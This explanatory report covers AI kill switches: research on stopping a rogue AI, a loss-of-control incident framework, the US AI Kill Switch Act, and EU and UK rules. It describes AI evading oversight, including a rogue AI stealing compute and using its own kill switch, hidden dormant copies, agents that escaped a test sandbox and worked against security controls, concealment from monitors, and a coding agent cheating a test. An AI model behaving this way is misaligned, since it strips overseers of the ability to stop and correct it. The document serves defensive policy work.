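A hunter/killer AI could work openly in large data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. But tight human control might make the hunter too weak to win, and looser control might create a second rogue AI. Vermeer suggests giving digital vermin a kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards, but adds that the rogue AI might find and use the switch.

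Vermeer considers none of the three measures reliable, though he thinks AI tools, while still speculative, are relatively more likely to work than the other two. He recommends preventing such a crisis and planning with other countries in advance. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2025), by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, reports on four runs of an exercise in which people playing senior American officials had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

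Vermeer's study left out measures that need cooperation between countries, so it doesn't show that every worldwide shutdown is almost impossible. Governments and cloud companies that had already agreed on a plan might be able to stop the largest models worldwide with many local shutdowns, because those models can run in relatively few places.

### Matching the response to the danger

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates emergencies in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. People need a response plan for the first kind. A plan wouldn't help with the second, so people can only prepare beforehand. For example, manufacturers could build robots that stop working without regular authorisation from people, and power stations could have physical shutdown controls that software can't override. Gruetzemacher hopes such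 measures would turn some of the impossible cases into extremely costly ones.

He divides the extremely costly cases again, according to whether an AI is deliberately working against people or they have lost control by accident. Accidents include agents that interact too fast for anyone to supervise, and the kind of gradual dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The responses fall into three classes:

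| | The AI works against people | People lose control by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: little effect on critical infrastructure | Monitor closely, isolate particular systems, use other AI systems against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve |
| Class 1: substantial restrictions | Shut down networks, deny access to computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
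| Class 2: widespread shutdown | Shut down power and production | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic, easily reset circuit breakers like those that halt trading when the stock market falls. Against a hostile AI, he recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, each needing approval from more senior officials than the last. These measures have to stay in place until people have removed the threat, because the AI may have hidden dormant copies that would restart once the measures were lifted. In the worst case, replacing the computers and network equipment might be the only way to be nearly certain the threat is gone.

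July's incident doesn't fit neatly into either column, because OpenAI's agents worked together against the company's security controls but nobody has reported that they resisted being stopped. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework lacks a way to recognise which kind of emergency is under way, although the choice of response depends on it.

He also suggests that people should use a measure once the harm from an incident is about as great as the harm the measure would do. That threshold seems too low if the warning may be false or the measure may fail. Suppose a warning is correct with probability *p*, and a measure that does damage *C* has a probability *q* of preventing harm *D*. The measure is worthwhile on average only if

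*p* × *q* × *D* > *C*

If the warning has a 50% chance of being correct and the measure has a 20% chance of working, *D* must be more than ten times *C* to justify the measure. Vermeer's global options have a very high *C* and probably a low *q*, so only an extreme threat could justify them. Pausing a test run has a low *C* and usually works, so OpenAI can reasonably do it even when an alert is doubtful.

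Preparation also reduces *C*. A country with emergency food supplies and backup power can shut down infrastructure with less harm, and Gruetzemacher expects its leaders to be more willing to do so.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use even a simple local switch, because shutting down a system is expensive and helps their competitors. A law could change this by making it more expensive to leave a dangerous system running. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, a bill that would require kill switches. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised the idea of mandatory kill switches in September.

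Lieu's 13 July draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could revise these definitions every year.

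A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the system down. It would have 15 days to report any of these incidents after learning of it:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
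- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, for instance by getting hold of its own weights without permission.

If DHS determined that such an incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, but only after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill probably wouldn't have authorised the forced withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June, because no such incident had occurred. The government was worried about a weakness in the model's safeguards.

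After a shutdown order, the company would have to preserve the model weights and the records of the system's activity, which would help investigators. Keeping the weights would also let the company restore the model later, as with other withdrawn models. But the company would have to protect them from theft, and the draft sets no security standard for that.

The maximum fine is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a model ($20 million a day) could lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines. DHS could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, which might be a stronger threat.

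### Two cases that test the bill

A company that only publishes model weights for others to download would probably not be covered, because it doesn't provide a hosted service and would be unlikely to earn $500 million from a model it gives away. DHS could change the definition, and the draft would require it to consider how companies make weights available. Even if the definition changed, the company couldn't shut down copies on other people's computers. The bill could cover a cloud company that sold access to the same model, if the cloud company earned enough from it.

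Rep. Ted Lieu has concentrated on models whose weights are not public. In his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he said that "advanced closed-weight models" were already carrying out unauthorised hacks. The bill is much better suited to that problem than to recalling an open-weight model.

The second case is July's escape, which Lieu (2026) used to argue for the bill in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*. All four kinds of incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, or provoking bad behaviour from it, to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the July breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released.

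This exception is sensible because without it, companies would have to report every laboratory experiment in which a model sabotaged a shutdown, and they might run fewer experiments. But it could also cover a test that had got out of control. A lawyer could argue that the exception stopped applying once the agents left the sandbox, because the draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. The draft doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue the opposite.

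The bill might more easily cover the agents' first unauthorised messages, because they appeared during training, which isn't obviously testing. If they counted as an incident, OpenAI would have had to report them within 15 days of noticing them, by about 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. But it is unclear whether the bill covers a model that a company uses only internally, even if the company sells other models.

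Congress could fix this by limiting the exception to behaviour that stays inside the test environment. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, already has a narrower exception. It excludes a model's deception of its developer only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior."

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. House Democrats had just elected Lieu chair of their caucus, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before its term ended in early January. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by then, he will have to reintroduce it.

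Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that AI safety groups support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that no existing law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models.

### State law

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The requirement covered only training and copies the developers controlled, so it had the same gap for downloaded weights as the federal bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

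Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) describes how the same state senator, Scott Wiener, tried again with the bill that became SB 53. Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but not to maintain a shutdown capability. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed that December, also focuses on safety policies and incident reports.

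A second federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would, as introduced, stop states from adding new requirements on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In November, one of its sponsors proposed letting states keep stronger rules, but Broadband Breakfast reported that no revised bill had followed.

### The European Union and Britain

The EU's AI Act requires that a *high-risk* system, such as one that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid, let the person overseeing it intervene or interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure." The system must also come to a halt in a safe state, which addresses Perez's point that an abrupt stop can cause harm. The requirement depends on what a system is for, so it could leave out a dangerous agent in a low-risk job, and it probably wouldn't cover the freight company's booking agent.

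This duty isn't yet in force. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amendment postponed it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices.

The Act also gives authorities power over systems already on the market. National regulators can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk, normally with a deadline of no more than 15 working days. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the European Commission can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers over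 general-purpose models took effect in August 2026.

The Commission's powers go further than the American bill in one respect, because the Commission doesn't have to wait for an incident and can make its request to a company that publishes weights. That company still couldn't retrieve the copies, and the process is too slow for an attack that takes hours.

Members of the House of Lords called for a special emergency power, according to Kelly (2026) in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, but the British government decided against one. On 11 September the Cabinet Office replied that the country "cannot simply turn AI off", Lloyd (2026) reports in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*. The government's reason, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain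 would achieve little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI, found the decision understandable. He thought one country's switch would be mostly ineffective without cooperation from the companies and infrastructure operators involved, according to the Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026). In mid-September, Parliament had not yet voted on the proposal.

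The government is right that blocking British users wouldn't stop an agent on an American server from attacking British computers. But that argument is less persuasive for an agent running in a British data centre, which British authorities might be the only ones able to shut down. If Vermeer is right that a worldwide response would depend on many local and national ones, each country needs someone with the authority to carry out its part.

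### Objections to a single switch

Some critics think the image of a switch is misleading. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Hall the image is "reductive" for such a complicated web of technologies. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers to think of a kill switch as a set of actions that stop, isolate or safely reduce a system. He said companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making one work.

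The criticism applies to the bill's name more than to its contents. Under the draft, DHS would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require gradual measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. But being able to take these measures wouldn't ensure that a company noticed a problem in time, and both Baker and Kahana consider better monitoring a high priority.

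Other objections are about the harm that whoever controls the switch could do. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that an order could interrupt businesses that rely on the model. The draft requires a company to notify users of an order only "to the extent practicable", so the freight company might not learn of the order until its agent stopped booking trucks. An attacker who gained control of the switch could cause the same disruption on purpose.

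A government could also misuse the power to shut down AI systems. After the brief loss of Fable 5, some Europeans feared that the US government could cut off American AI for political reasons. The bill's fourth kind of incident is very broad, since a coding agent that cheats to pass a test is arguably pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. Officials who wanted to punish a company could probably find an incident that qualified, although they would have to keep the response proportionate and report it to Congress.

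Under the draft, the company can appeal, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS then has five days to decide. If DHS doesn't answer, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court, but the draft sets no deadline for the court's decision. The government suspended Fable 5 for only 19 days, and a suspension that short could easily end before a court ruled on whether the order was legal.
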